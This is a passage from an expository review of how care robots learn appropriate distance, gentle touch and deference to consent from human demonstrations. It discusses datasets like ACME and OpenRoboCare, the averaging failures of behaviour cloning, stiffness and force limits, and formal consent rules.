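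Participants rated the early move as safer and smoother than all the alternatives, and as more polite than slowing down or carrying on, though not clearly more polite than stopping. The robot made this move 8 m away, far outside anybody's personal space. People seem to have liked evidence that the robot had noticed them, early enough for them to stop worrying about it. Part of the effect may also be due to the extra room participants had, because the robot that moved over early ran 45 cm from the wall, while the others ran 65 cm from it. At blind corners, where the robot could not see anyone 8 m away, no behaviour was rated clearly best.

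Shiba and colleagues wrote the rule by hand, rather than deriving it from demonstrations, after a pilot with ten people. The participants found a reaction at 6 m uncomfortably late and a reaction at 10 m sometimes confusing. A recording of two neighbours passing in a corridor would contain the same information only if the camera was already running when they were 8 m apart.

### When the other person cannot step back

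The participants in the corridor could move away from the robot themselves, and some told the interviewers they would rather make room for it than have it do anything special. But a person in bed can say "stop" and still be unable to step back, and a person in a wheelchair may need several seconds to move out of the way.

When two people walk past each other, both help create the gap between them, so a robot that copies one person's movement from a recording may not keep the same distance from someone who stays still. Suppose each pedestrian steps 0.4 m to the side, so that they pass with their centres 0.8 m apart. A robot that has learned one pedestrian's movement will also step 0.4 m to the side. If it meets a person in a parked wheelchair, who doesn't move aside, it will pass 0.4 m from the person's centre, which is probably close enough to hit the wheels.

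How a given distance feels also depends on the person's posture. One of the robots in the recordings discussed below is 1.33 m tall, which is roughly chest height on a standing adult, but it would loom over someone lying down. People also tend to be less comfortable when a robot passes behind them, where they can hear but not see it. Someone strapped into a wheelchair facing a window cannot turn round to look, as a standing person could.

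The distances people keep from each other are a reasonable starting point for a robot that moves among people on their feet, provided it also reacts early. Someone who cannot move cannot step away, so the robot has to keep the distance itself, and it should probably be slower to assume that silence means comfort. The motion data will include these adjustments only if some of it was recorded with people who could not move.

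### Recordings of robots in crowds

For several years, engineers have been collecting demonstrations of social navigation, in which a robot moves among people in a way that respects their expectations as well as avoiding collisions. For SCAND, which Haresh Karnan and colleagues released in 2022, operators steered two robots by remote control among pedestrians for 522 minutes. For MuSoHu (2023), Duc Nguyen and colleagues recorded 1,138 minutes of people walking through crowds while carrying the sensors a robot would have. This method is cheaper and the motion looks natural, but pedestrians are reacting to a person, and they may give a robot more or less room than they give a person.

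In *ACME*, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such collection so far. Teams at eight sites in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany recorded 29.35 hours of data from seven robots: two robot dogs, two suitcase-shaped robots, a four-wheeled rover and two mobile service robots. Overhead cameras recorded another 43.5 hours of pedestrians. The teams extracted about 72,000 individual paths from this footage and checked them by hand.

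The method was stricter than in the earlier collections. Operators chose a destination before each trip and marked its start and end. When they steered remotely, they stood as far away as was safe so that passers-by would think the robot was driving itself. They looked for narrow corridors, blind corners and crowds, and every trip included at least one encounter with a person. Seven of the eight sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum, so nearly everyone in the recordings is presumably standing or walking and in reasonable health.

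#### What differs between countries

To compare pedestrians, the researchers took every pair of moving people who came within 4 m of each other and noted where each was at the closest point. The clearest difference was in the side on which they passed. In Germany and the United States people overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, though less consistently, and the tendency weakened in narrow corridors. (Spain is missing from the comparison because the team there had no overhead camera.)

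In open areas, people kept similar distances in front of them at all sites, though slightly shorter in Germany and slightly longer in the United States. In corridors, people at the American and Singaporean sites kept about 2.5 m in front of them. People also accepted less space at their sides in corridors than in open areas. Marpally and colleagues do not attribute this difference to culture, because one "wide corridor" may be wider than another.

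The same caution applies to most of the comparison. Visitors in the Japanese museum walked slowly, but they were looking at exhibits. The German recordings were all made outdoors. Germany and Singapore had one site each and Japan had two, so a difference between Bonn and Tokyo could come from comparing an outdoor path with a museum gallery. The finding about which side people pass on is more convincing, because it held at several American sites and matches the side of the road on which people drive.

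#### When robots said "excuse me"

ACME is unusually interesting for care because the teams at four sites also recorded speech. The remotely operated robots in Singapore and Spain could play three phrases, "Excuse me", "Please give way" and "Attention, robot here". Operators used the first two in similar situations, when people blocked the path or the robot had to pass close to them. They used the third in thinner crowds, at doorways and blind corners, or near someone looking at a phone. The robot dog in Singapore is only 40 cm high and easy to overlook, and its operators used the third phrase in a wider range of situations than the operators of the taller robot in Spain.

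With the suitcase robots in Japan, by contrast, the operator walked along holding the handle, said "excuse me" aloud, and pressed a button to log it. Operators did this much less often, and frequently when nobody was close to the robot. They said it after making someone change course at a distance, or when cutting between people and what those people were looking at.

The same two words therefore had different uses. The remote operators mostly used them to ask people to let the robot through, while the people holding the suitcases used them to acknowledge a disturbance. A policy trained on both sets of recordings without labels to separate them could confuse the two uses, apologising when it needs to get past or asking to get past people it has already interrupted. The Japanese logs are also valuable because each button press records a skilled person's judgement that they had just intruded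 on somebody, including cases where the distance alone would have looked polite.

#### How existing models cope

Marpally and colleagues tested two pretrained models, ViNT and NoMaD, which steer a robot using camera images. They compared the path each model proposed with the path the demonstrator took.

| Model and error | SCAND | MuSoHu | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT, distance from the demonstrator's final position | 0.46 m | 0.83 m | 0.85 m |
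| ViNT, average error in heading | 3.7° | 10.2° | 8.2° |
| NoMaD, distance from the demonstrator's final position | 0.79 m | 1.53 m | 1.44 m |
| NoMaD, average error in heading | 4.1° | 11.8° | 11.7° |

Both models trained on SCAND, so their better results on it are expected. Their position errors nearly double on MuSoHu and ACME, though ACME is not clearly the harder of the two. The figures also don't show that ViNT is the better model. The paper's totals imply that ViNT predicts five points along the path and NoMaD eight, so NoMaD's final position probably lies further ahead, where errors are larger.

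An error of 0.85 m is larger than the width of Hall's personal zone, which is about 75 cm. Some of that error will be harmless, such as when a robot reaches the right place a second late. The measure also penalises a robot that passed just as politely on the other side, which makes similarity to a demonstrated path a problematic test score.

### The average of left and right

Passing on the other side causes a worse problem in training. Suppose a person is standing in the middle of a corridor and a robot is coming straight towards them. Half the demonstrators passed 0.8 m to the left of the person and half passed 0.8 m to the right. Engineers then train a policy by behaviour cloning with squared error, and the policy has to choose a single sideways offset *a*, in metres, with left as negative. Its average error is:

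$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+0.8)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-0.8)^2 = a^2 + 0.64$$

The error is smallest at *a* = 0, where the person is standing. The policy that best fits the demonstrations therefore drives into the person, even though every demonstrator avoided them. Passing properly on either side gives an error of 1.28, twice the error for driving into the person.

An uneven split only helps if it is very uneven. When a share *p* of the demonstrators goes left, the best offset under squared error is:

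$$a^{*} = 0.8\,(1-2p)$$

If 70% of the demonstrators pass on the left, the robot aims 0.32 m left of the person's centre. For a person 50 cm wide and a robot 60 cm wide, the centres must be more than 0.55 m apart to avoid contact. The robot's offset reaches 0.55 m only if about 84% of the demonstrators choose the same side, and even then the robot brushes against the person.

The averaging failure arises when demonstrators made different choices in situations that the policy's inputs do not distinguish. More demonstrations do not help, because they leave the average unchanged, but inputs that distinguish the situations can. For example, if demonstrators went left whenever the person stood slightly to the right, and the camera shows where the person stood, the policy can learn a separate response for each case.

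#### Methods that choose a side

Several kinds of policy can represent two good answers without blending them. One divides the possible offsets into bins and learns how likely each bin is, so the robot can pick a likely one. Another outputs several bell curves, one for each cluster of demonstrations. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible movement remains, which here would be a pass on the left or the right. Inverse reinforcement learning can also avoid blending. Under a reward that penalises closeness, both sides score equally well and the middle scores badly, so a planner that maximises the reward can take either side.

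The robot also has to stick with its choice. If it chooses again ten times a second, it may start left, then switch to right, and veer towards the person as it switches. Planning a stretch of path at once makes this less likely.

#### Two methods from 2026

In *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026) train on whole paths for a related reason: to stop small errors from accumulating. Their system represents the robot and each person as points in a network, learns how much weight to give each connection, and compresses the crowd into a fixed-length summary. It uses that summary to predict both the robot's path and how the crowd will change, so that the robot can move before someone gets in its way. They recorded 160 demonstrations in a simulated warehouse with four to seven pedestrians and compared four methods.

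| Method | Average times within 45 cm of someone | Average times within 1.2 m | Closest distance | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.26 | 1.38 | 0.97 m | 88% |
| Diffusion policy | 0.20 | 1.31 | 1.04 m | 91% |
| Behaviour cloning with the crowd summary | 0.15 | 1.38 | 1.08 m | 97.5% |
| Crowd summary and whole paths | 0.09 | 1.11 | 1.17 m | 98% |

On recordings from SCAND, the full method collided 0.04 times on average, and plain behaviour cloning 0.95 times. The full method's closest distance to a pedestrian averaged 1.28 m, compared with 1.39 m for the human operators. The pedestrians were replayed from the recordings, so they could not step aside if the robot took a different path. This makes the test a somewhat better guide to how the robot would perform around people who can't move.

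The diffusion policy performed worse than the full method, even though it can represent passing on either side and the full method cannot. Kartal and colleagues suggest that 160 demonstrations were too few for it. Their own method is still subject to the averaging problem in principle, because it predicts a single bell curve for the robot's position at each moment. In the corridor example, the best-fitting curve is centred on the person, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m. A planner could at least use the wide spread to detect a problem. The full method may have done well because the pedestrians' positions in these scenarios usually determined which side to take.

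Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAIN*, give the policy more information about the people it meets. They first train a large "teacher" network on SCAND, using camera images, the robot's past path and three-dimensional skeletons of up to ten people. A smaller "student" network then learns to reproduce the demonstrated path and the teacher's internal summary of the scene from only images and a goal position. On about 2,000 new samples from another robot, the student's path was on average 0.58 m from the demonstrator's, compared with 0.75 m for the best existing model.

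A student model whose teacher received no skeleton data did almost as well, at 0.585 m, so body language seems to explain little of the gain. Some of the advantage came from giving HUMAIN its goal as coordinates, while ViNT, NoMaD and a similar model called GNM receive a picture of the destination. Song and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in final position to this difference.

HUMAIN trains on squared error, so an even split between left and right would make it fail too. In a trial on a real robot, it still steered left when someone approached diagonally from the right, and right when they came from the left. In these cases the camera showed which side was free. The researchers also observed that the existing models tended to drive straight on regardless of who was there. One of them, NoMaD, is a diffusion policy, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Robots spend most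 of their time driving straight, which probably contributes. Song and colleagues removed scenes with little turning from their own training data.

#### Pooling countries

The averaging problem returns in ACME because its data come from several countries. Of its 29.35 hours of robot data, 15.42 come from Japan and Singapore, where people usually pass on the left, and 13.93 from the United States, Spain and Germany, where they usually pass on the right. With passes at 0.8 m, a policy trained with squared error would learn an offset of about 4 cm to the left of the person's centre. This assumes that the operators followed local custom, that encounters were equally frequent everywhere, and that the policy cannot tell which country it is in.

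A diffusion policy would avoid the collision but still get the norm wrong, because it would go left about 53% of the time in every country. In Michigan, an oncoming pedestrian keeps to their right, which is the robot's left, so in about half of all encounters the robot would move into the path of someone following the local custom. Training on absolute error, which favours the majority, would make the robot go left every time, which is wrong in Michigan. A diffusion policy can represent both customs, but it needs an input that indicates which one applies.

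Giving the policy the country as an input, or training it only on local recordings, would fix this. Having it infer the country from camera images is riskier because most sites used a different model of robot. The policy might learn to keep left whenever the camera is at a certain height, and then do the same in a Bonn hospital that buys the model the Singapore team used.

Hospitals and nursing homes probably have the same problem on a smaller scale. Staff on one ward may approach beds from the window side and staff on another from the door side, each for a good reason. A robot trained on recordings from both wards could learn to head for the foot of the bed, which staff on neither ward would consider right.

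### The three questions applied to distance

Almost any recording of movement captures distance, but it often leaves out the facts that make a distance appropriate. Kartal and colleagues' system receives each person as a point on the floor, so a wheelchair user and a jogger at the same spot look identical in a single frame. Camera images can show the wheelchair, and a skeleton can show that someone is lying down. Neither shows whether a visitor at the bedside is a daughter or a doctor, although Hall's zones depend most on such relationships. They also don't show that a particular resident dislikes anyone standing behind her.

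ACME improves on earlier collections most in its variation. It covers several countries, corridor widths, and crowd densities, and its American sites make it possible to separate custom from place to some extent. Care requires different variation. Recordings from campuses and a museum can teach a robot to pass a student on the correct side, but not how far to stay from a bed when it has no task there. The most useful additions would be matched cases, such as the same corridor with a person standing and then sitting in a wheelchair, or the same caregiver entering the same room to wash someone and then to leave a glass of water. Yielding to urgent patients needs its own examples, which belong under deference.

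People who are free to move visibly react to breaches of their personal space. Pedestrians speed up, turn their shoulders or step aside, and overhead cameras record these movements. The apologies logged in Japan identify other breaches where the path looks fine. However, three of the ACME sites masked people's whole bodies in the images to protect their privacy, which removed some of the evidence before anyone could train on it. The teams released posture estimates instead, which preserve a turned shoulder but not a frown. For a resident who cannot step aside, a frown, a stiffened neck or a face turned to the wall may be the only sign that the robot has come too close.

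## Gentleness

Unlike distance, force is missing from most recordings of two people. It is also only part of what makes a touch gentle:

- **Force** is how hard the hand presses, measured in newtons (N). An apple resting on the palm presses with about 1 N.
- **Speed** includes how fast the hand arrives and how fast it then moves over the skin.
- **Contact area** determines how concentrated the force is. A push of 2 N through 1 cm² of fingertip is 80 times more concentrated than the same push through an 80 cm² sponge.
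- **Warning** is whatever tells the person that the touch is coming, such as a sentence, a glance or a slow reach.
- **Apparent purpose** is what the person thinks the touch is for.

The first three are physical quantities that a sensor could measure. The other two depend on what the care recipient notices and believes.

### What each kind of recording captures

| Part of gentleness | Video | Motion-capture suit | Pressure-sensing skin on the care recipient |
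|---|---|---|---|
| Force | only indirectly, as dented skin | no | yes |
| Speed | roughly | yes | only as contact moves between sensors |
| Contact area | partly, because the hand hides it | no | as finely as the sensors are spaced |
| Warning | yes, if it includes sound | gestures only | no |
| Apparent purpose | often, from the tools and setting | no | no |

Video is least informative at the moment of contact, because the caregiver's hand covers the spot it is touching. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn with force or touch sensing, distinguishes two kinds of sensor that can supply the missing information. Force sensors in a robot's wrist or joints measure the overall load, while tactile sensors measure local detail, such as how the pressure is distributed. For example, a wrist sensor can give the same 2 N reading whether the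 robot presses with a flat palm or a knuckle.

Simple pressure-sensing skins also have a limitation: they measure a push into the sensor but not the sideways drag of a cloth, which can tear fragile skin. Recording every aspect of gentleness therefore requires combining several methods.

### OpenRoboCare

*OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu et al., 2025) combined more kinds of data on care tasks than any earlier work. It recorded 21 occupational therapists, who help people manage everyday activities such as washing and dressing. Nineteen were final-year students and two were licensed, and the most experienced had worked for more than 40 years.

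Each therapist performed 15 tasks once, on one of two manikins. The tasks were a sponge bath, help with a bedpan, hair brushing, two transfers between bed and wheelchair using a sling lift, and ten kinds of dressing or undressing. The 315 sessions produced 19.8 hours of data, an average of just under four minutes per session.

Each therapist wore a hat and gloves with motion-capture markers, and glasses that tracked their gaze. Three depth cameras filmed the room. Each manikin had 44 fabric sensors, made of a film whose electrical resistance falls under pressure, and the team calibrated every sensor against a precise force gauge. Another camera recorded the therapists describing their actions aloud, and therapists later used this footage to divide the tasks into labelled steps.

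#### What the recordings show

Contact forces during bathing were typically about 0.1 to 2 N, while turning or repositioning the body could take more than 20 to 30 N. The therapists generally pressed harder on the limbs than on the torso because they used the limbs as levers. A bath includes both kinds of contact, since the caregiver has to turn the person to reach their back. A robot limited to 2 N could wash an arm but not turn anyone over. Raising the limit to 30 N for the whole bath would allow the robot to scrub the arm painfully hard.

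Some of the gentleness was in the order of movements, which motion capture records well. To roll a manikin, therapists bent its far knee and pressed on it, so that the pelvis turned first, then the upper body, the shoulders and finally the head. This keeps the roll slow and controlled, which helps people who get dizzy.

The therapists also looked at a body part about 2 seconds before touching it. Liang and colleagues suggest using this interval to decide how far ahead a robot should plan. The look may also serve as a warning, because someone who sees a caregiver look at their elbow has time to expect a touch there. A robot that copies only the therapists' hand movements would omit the look.

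#### What they leave out

Each sensor covers about 50 square inches, or a square with 18 cm sides, so the skin shows which part of the body a therapist touched, but not whether they used a fingertip or a palm. A short wipe can also begin and end on one sensor. Very light, broad touches may be hard to measure, because the sensors respond stably to pressures between 0.05 and 3 N/cm², and 2 N spread over an 80 cm² sponge is only 0.025 N/cm².

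The therapists' speech is a poor source of warnings because they were describing the procedure for whoever would label it. A policy trained on that speech might learn to describe a wash without addressing the person it is washing.

The most serious limitation, as in the Dry-AIREC recordings, is the manikin, which cannot flinch, refuse or feel exposed. Therapists were told to pat the skin gently, as they would with a real care recipient, so the light forces show how they would treat an imagined person. When therapists roll someone, they place their hands on the far side of the body partly so they can watch for discomfort. The recordings include this position, but the manikin never shows discomfort.

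One manikin weighed 68 kg and the other 17 kg, about as much as a four-year-old child, so the forces needed to turn the lighter one are probably too low to turn an adult. To insert a bedpan, therapists rolled the heavier manikin onto its side instead of lifting its hips.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their care recipients were completely passive, and plan to study people who can partly help with their own care. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that the people who most need robotic assistance are the least represented in existing datasets, and that collecting data from them is risky. Therapists could at least wash one another, since a healthy colleague would pull away from cold water or a rough cloth, though not react exactly as a patient does.

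### One path, many forces

Suppose a robot copies the path of a therapist's hand along someone's forearm. Most learned policies output target positions, and a controller then pulls the robot's arm towards each target as if by a spring:

$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

*F* is the force once the robot's arm has stopped moving, *K* is the stiffness in newtons per metre, and the bracket is the position error, the distance between the target and the robot's hand. If the patient's forearm is 1 cm thicker than the one in the recording, the target lies 1 cm below the skin. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the robot presses with 10 N, five times the most that therapists typically used for bathing. At 100 N/m, it presses with 1 N. The path is the same in both cases and doesn't indicate which stiffness to use.

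This slightly exaggerates the difference, because flesh compresses too. If the forearm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the forces become 5 N and about 0.9 N.

A path recorded at the surface of the skin has another problem, which is that a robot following it perfectly would barely press at all. To press with 2 N, the target has to be below the surface, and how far below depends on the stiffness:

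| Stiffness | Target depth for 2 N | Force if the arm is 1 cm thicker | Force if the arm is 1 cm thinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N/m | 2 cm | 3 N | 1 N |
| 1,000 N/m | 2 mm | 12 N | none, because the hand misses the skin |

A soft robot arm tolerates differences between bodies much better, but it is less suitable for heavy work. To push with 30 N at a stiffness of 100 N/m, the target would have to be 30 cm beyond the robot's hand, and if the person suddenly rolled away, the hand would lunge after them. At 1,000 N/m, the distance is only 3 cm. This is one reason to change stiffness between reaching and lifting, as the repositioning-care team did.

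#### When the policy can react

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, point out that stiffness settings matter less for a learned policy than for a replayed path, because a policy that senses the arm has been pushed off course can move its target in response. To show this, they trained two policies through trial and error. One held its position against random pushes despite a soft controller. The other gave way smoothly despite a stiff controller, because its reward allowed it to be pushed aside but penalised abrupt corrections.

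A cloned policy could therefore learn to move a stiff robot arm gently, but it would need demonstrations in which someone pushes back and the demonstrator gives way. A manikin never pushes back of its own accord. Many policies also output a short sequence of movements at a time, and until the next update, the controller alone determines how the robot responds. If the person jerks their arm 3 cm towards the robot in that interval, a controller stiffness of 1,000 N/m adds as much as 30 N of force.

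Behaviour cloning worked best in these experiments with soft, heavily damped settings, so the settings that help a robot learn may also be comfortable for a person. However, Bronars and colleagues found that large robot datasets rarely report their stiffness values, and that the robots in them followed commands so closely that the settings were probably stiff. Someone reusing those recordings for care would be using a stiffness setting chosen for handling objects, without knowing its value.

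One remedy is to have the policy choose a stiffness along with each target, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes, while touch sensors determine where the arm should yield. The paper cites OmniTacTune, in which a small additional network reads touch signals and adjusts an existing policy's movements. The policy's success rate on tasks involving contact rose from 5–40% to 85–100% after 40 to 80 minutes of practice on the real robot. Practising on a person would be much harder to justify, because the robot would be trying to touch them each time it failed.

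### When firmer contact feels better

A study of older people walking with a robot suggests that gentleness is not simply low force, and that it would be a mistake to train a robot to be gentle only by penalising force.

In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people aged 68 to 88 to walk a 10-metre path in a Heidelberg hospital with a wheeled humanoid called TIAGo Pro. Each person tried four kinds of contact in random order. An experimenter steered the robot, which waited for participants to put their hand or arm in place before it set off.

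| Contact | Median force | Pleasantness of contact (out of 5) | Overall rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.6 |
| Hand on the robot's wrist | 9.0 N | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Arms linked | 5.9 N | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Forearm resting on the robot's forearm | 14.3 N | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The lightest contact received the worst score on every question, and the firmest received the best overall rating. Participants said they felt secure with their forearm on the robot's because more of the arm was in contact with it.

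However, the force partly depended on comfort, because the participants decided how heavily to lean. When linking arms, many were unsure where to put their arm, and some only pretended to touch the robot. They described its hard plastic arm as uncomfortable and too rigid, and pressing harder would not have made the contact pleasant. A low force reading can therefore mean either that a touch is gentle or that the person is avoiding it.

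The firmest contact also had only a small advantage over no contact, at 0.3 points. Skin-conductance responses suggested slightly more stress when participants linked arms or rested their forearm on the robot than when they walked without contact, though the robot's warm surface may have affected the sensors. All the participants were healthy and could walk unaided. The robot's top speed of 0.5 metres per second was less than half their usual pace, and some found it too slow. Someone who needs the support might care more about a steady arm and less about the speed.

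This creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. If the reward only penalizes pressure, demonstrations of supportive contact look like mistakes or evidence that caregivers care little about gentleness. The reward features would have to distinguish a hand pressing on someone from an arm the person has chosen to lean on, even when the force is the same.

### The same touch with a different purpose

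*Touched by a robot* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2011) first reported an experiment in which a robot called Cody wiped people's forearms in exactly the same way for two different stated reasons, and *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (2013) describes it more fully. Participants lay in a hospital bed while Cody reached over, lowered a towel-covered pad onto the forearm, moved it 14 cm one way and back at about 4 cm per second, and withdrew. It pressed with 2.44 N on average. Its stiffness towards the forearm was below 60 N/m, so by the spring formula (force equals stiffness times displacement) its target position was at least 4 cm below the surface.

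The robot told half of the 56 participants that the touch was for cleaning. It told the others, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." Ten of the 28 people in the comfort group agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning group. On a seven-point scale, people rated the cleaning touch 4.8 for necessity and the comforting touch 2.9.

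The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, because the researchers excluded six people who had misunderstood why the robot was touching them, and patients will sometimes misunderstand too. The participants were also aged 18 to 29, mostly engineering students, and did not need cleaning or comfort. But the preference also applies to human touch. Chen and colleagues describe earlier observations in which older patients were comfortable only with nurses' task-related touches on the arm and shoulder.

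Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, found a similar preference among 163 people who watched videos online. Viewers rated a robot's touch 7.32 out of 9 for appropriateness when it held a patient's wrist to take his temperature, but 4.50 when it patted his arm to comfort him. They also rated the temperature-taking as more natural, at 4.92 against 3.32. This study is weaker evidence about purpose than the earlier experiment, because holding a wrist and patting an arm are different movements, and the participants were not touched themselves.

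Viewers' judgments also depended on the robot's appearance. They thought Nao, a small humanoid, was warmer and more competent when it touched the patient. Touch made no clear difference to their view of Stretch, an earlier version of the wheeled robot in Brian Marquis's apartment. Nao also seemed more competent when it spoke with empathy, while Stretch seemed more competent when it sounded serious.

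These results suggest that a robot should not copy every gentle thing a caregiver does. Caregivers often rest a hand on someone's shoulder to reassure them, and a cloned policy would copy the gesture. Several viewers in Mazursky and colleagues' study called the comforting touch "creepy". One of the older people who walked with TIAGo Pro said that robots expressing human emotions are extremely unpleasant. People who are actually frightened or lonely may feel differently. Until someone asks them, it seems sensible to remove such gestures from the training data, or to label them as comfort so that engineers can switch them off.

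### Do warnings help?

Caregivers usually say what they are about to do. In the forearm experiment, however, people reacted less favourably when the robot spoke before touching them than when it spoke afterwards. They reported feeling more alert or on edge, and were more inclined to wish it had not touched them.

This is weak evidence against warnings. The comforting words did not mention touch, so half of the supposedly warned participants were not told what was coming. The experiment mainly compared speaking first with speaking last. Some participants also said the robot's voice startled them, and one described it as thundering.

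Measurements of sweat on participants' fingers suggest another explanation. The robot's first action increased arousal by a similar amount whether it spoke or reached out. The reach took about seven seconds, so everyone could see the arm coming, and the movement itself may have served as a warning. Someone who is asleep, has poor sight or is facing the wall would not get that warning.

When the researchers asked what would make the interaction more comfortable, 15 of the 56 participants requested a warning, and 11 of those had been touched without one. It would probably work better than anything the researchers tested if the robot quietly said it was about to touch the person, then reached slowly and visibly. The robot would still be announcing the touch rather than asking permission.

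### Learning one person's limits

Even a perfect recording of a therapist's forces would not show how much pressure a particular person likes on their stomach. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns this from what the person says during the task.

Their robot works with its whole arm. To wipe someone's far shoulder, it may have to lean on their stomach, and easing the pressure there can increase it on the chest. The system therefore learns which goals should take priority when they conflict. One goal is to follow the planned path. The others are to stay below a comfort limit for each body part *b* that the robot is touching, and the system measures a breach as:

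$$J_b = \max\big(0,\; f_b - f_b^{\max}\big)$$

Here *f_b* is the force on that body part and *f_b^max* is its limit. The controller pursues the highest-ranked goal first, and each lower goal only through movements that don't disturb the ones above it. For example, if limiting force on the stomach ranks above following the wiping path, the robot will leave part of the shoulder unwiped rather than lean too hard on the stomach.

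When something is uncomfortable, the system goes through these steps:

1. The person says so, for instance that their stomach hurts a bit. Software converts this into a body part and one of four requests: much less force, slightly less, slightly more or much more.
2. The robot adjusts the limit for that body part, stores the current situation and moves its arm to a safe position.
3. A simulation of the robot and the person starts from the stored situation. The learning algorithm tries out different rankings there, favouring those that have scored well and those it knows little about.
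4. Once the ranking has settled, the robot resumes the task with it.

This keeps most of the trial and error away from the person's body. Someone steers the robot by remote control in a motion demonstration to show it where to go, and the person in the bed tells it how hard it may press.

#### How well it works

In simulated bed baths with three artificial users, PrioriTouch exceeded comfort limits significantly less often than either a fixed ranking or a simple rule that prioritized the contact furthest over its limit. Eight people without visible mobility limitations also lay down while a robot wiped ground coffee from their arms and legs. Seven preferred PrioriTouch to the simple rule.

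Participants may have preferred PrioriTouch mostly because it cleaned better, since both methods already felt comfortable. On a five-point scale, task performance rose from 2.53 to 3.06, while comfort rose only from 4.65 to 4.82 and perceived safety from 4.59 to 4.65. Participants were also told to keep still, which removed the flinches that a caregiver would notice.

Ordinary language seems to be a good way to give such feedback. In a separate test with 11 people, ten preferred describing how they felt over requesting a change in newtons, and describing it took less mental effort. But the simulation took an average of 52 seconds to find a new ranking, falling to about 30 as the system learned, which is a long time to lie wet and partly uncovered. The method also only works if people can and will speak up, which excludes some residents with advanced dementia.

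#### Lighter touch or no touch

The system needs limits to start from before anyone has complained. Madan and colleagues asked 98 people, 49 of whom reported a disability, where they would accept a robot's touch, using a drawing of the body divided into 37 regions. Participants chose arms and hands most often, and hardly ever the buttocks or genitals. The researchers combined these answers with published estimates of the force at which pressure becomes painful:

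$$f_b^{\max} = 0.7 \times f_b^{\text{pain}} \times S_b$$

*S_b* is how often people chose a region, divided by how often they chose the most popular one. If pressure on a region becomes painful at 100 N and people chose it half as often as the most popular region, its limit is 0.7 × 100 × 0.5, or 35 N.

Unlike a safety cap on force, this formula accounts for what people find acceptable, but it turns reluctance to be touched into a lower permitted force. Someone who leaves the buttocks unmarked on the drawing may want a human to wash them there, or may want to do it themselves. They are probably not asking for a lighter touch, and a robot that presses half as hard has not respected either wish.

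## Deference to the care recipient

Deference means letting the care recipient's wishes determine the care, including a wish not to be touched at all. During a bed bath, this mostly means asking before each new step, waiting for an answer, and stopping if the person says no or pulls away. Deference also includes giving way, as when a porter pulls a trolley aside for a patient in more urgent need.

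Deference differs from obedience, which means carrying out commands. Suppose a son tells the robot to wash his mother while she is telling it to go away. An obedient robot has two conflicting orders, but a deferential one leaves her alone because it is her body. Her authority has limits, though. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that robots must be able to reject commands that would violate norms and could harm people. A request for a scalding bath is such a command. Deference lets her refuse anything the robot would do to her, but it doesn't require the robot to do whatever she asks.

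A robot can also be polite without deferring, for example by asking "May I wash your arm?" and then starting two seconds later whatever the answer. In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz propose consent as a research topic of its own, partly because robots' models of social cues have mostly covered fairly direct signals between one person and one robot.

Consent is harder to learn than distance or force because it depends on what the person said earlier. Whether a robot may wash her arm now can depend on something she said several minutes ago, even if she has been silent since.

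### A rule about the last signal

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, turned deference to the care recipient into a small test problem. At each time step, a robot either gives care to an ailing person or doesn't. The person occasionally signals consent or withdraws it. The robot should give care if and only if the last signal it received was consent.

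They wrote the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- **G** *p* means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- **X** *p* means that *p* is true at the next step.
- *p* **U** *q* means that *q* eventually becomes true, and *p* is true at every step until then.

With → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rule is:

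$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathsf{G}\big(\,&(\text{consentGiven} \rightarrow ((\mathsf{X}\,\text{careGiven})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{consentWithdrawn}))\\
\land\ &(\text{consentWithdrawn} \rightarrow ((\neg\mathsf{X}\,\text{careGiven})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{consentGiven}))\,\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The term *careGiven* records whether the robot gave care one step earlier. The rule is that whenever the person consents, the robot must give care until they withdraw consent, and whenever they withdraw it, the robot must give no care until they consent again.

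The formula differs from the plain-language rule in two ways that would matter at a bedside. It doesn't restrict the robot before the first signal, so the robot could start washing someone who has not yet answered. Because **U** requires the second event to happen eventually, the formula is also false if a person consents and never changes their mind. Both problems are easy to fix, but they show that even a short formal rule needs careful checking.

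Real consent is also more specific than a single yes or no. A resident may agree to have her arms washed but not her hair. Apeiron is developing a representation of consent for AI agents and plans to extend it to consent that involves several people.

### Why the learned reward failed

In the simulation, each of the two signals had a 10% chance of arriving at each step, and they never arrived together. In each of 500 trials, a planner that followed the formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from them, and the robot then acted on that reward for 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, the robot chose wrongly in 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

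Kasenberg and colleagues explain that standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the best action depends only on the current state. Their state recorded whether the person was consenting at that moment, whether they were withdrawing consent, and whether the robot had given care one step earlier. It did not include earlier signals, so in the 80% of steps without a new signal, it did not show whether the robot had permission.

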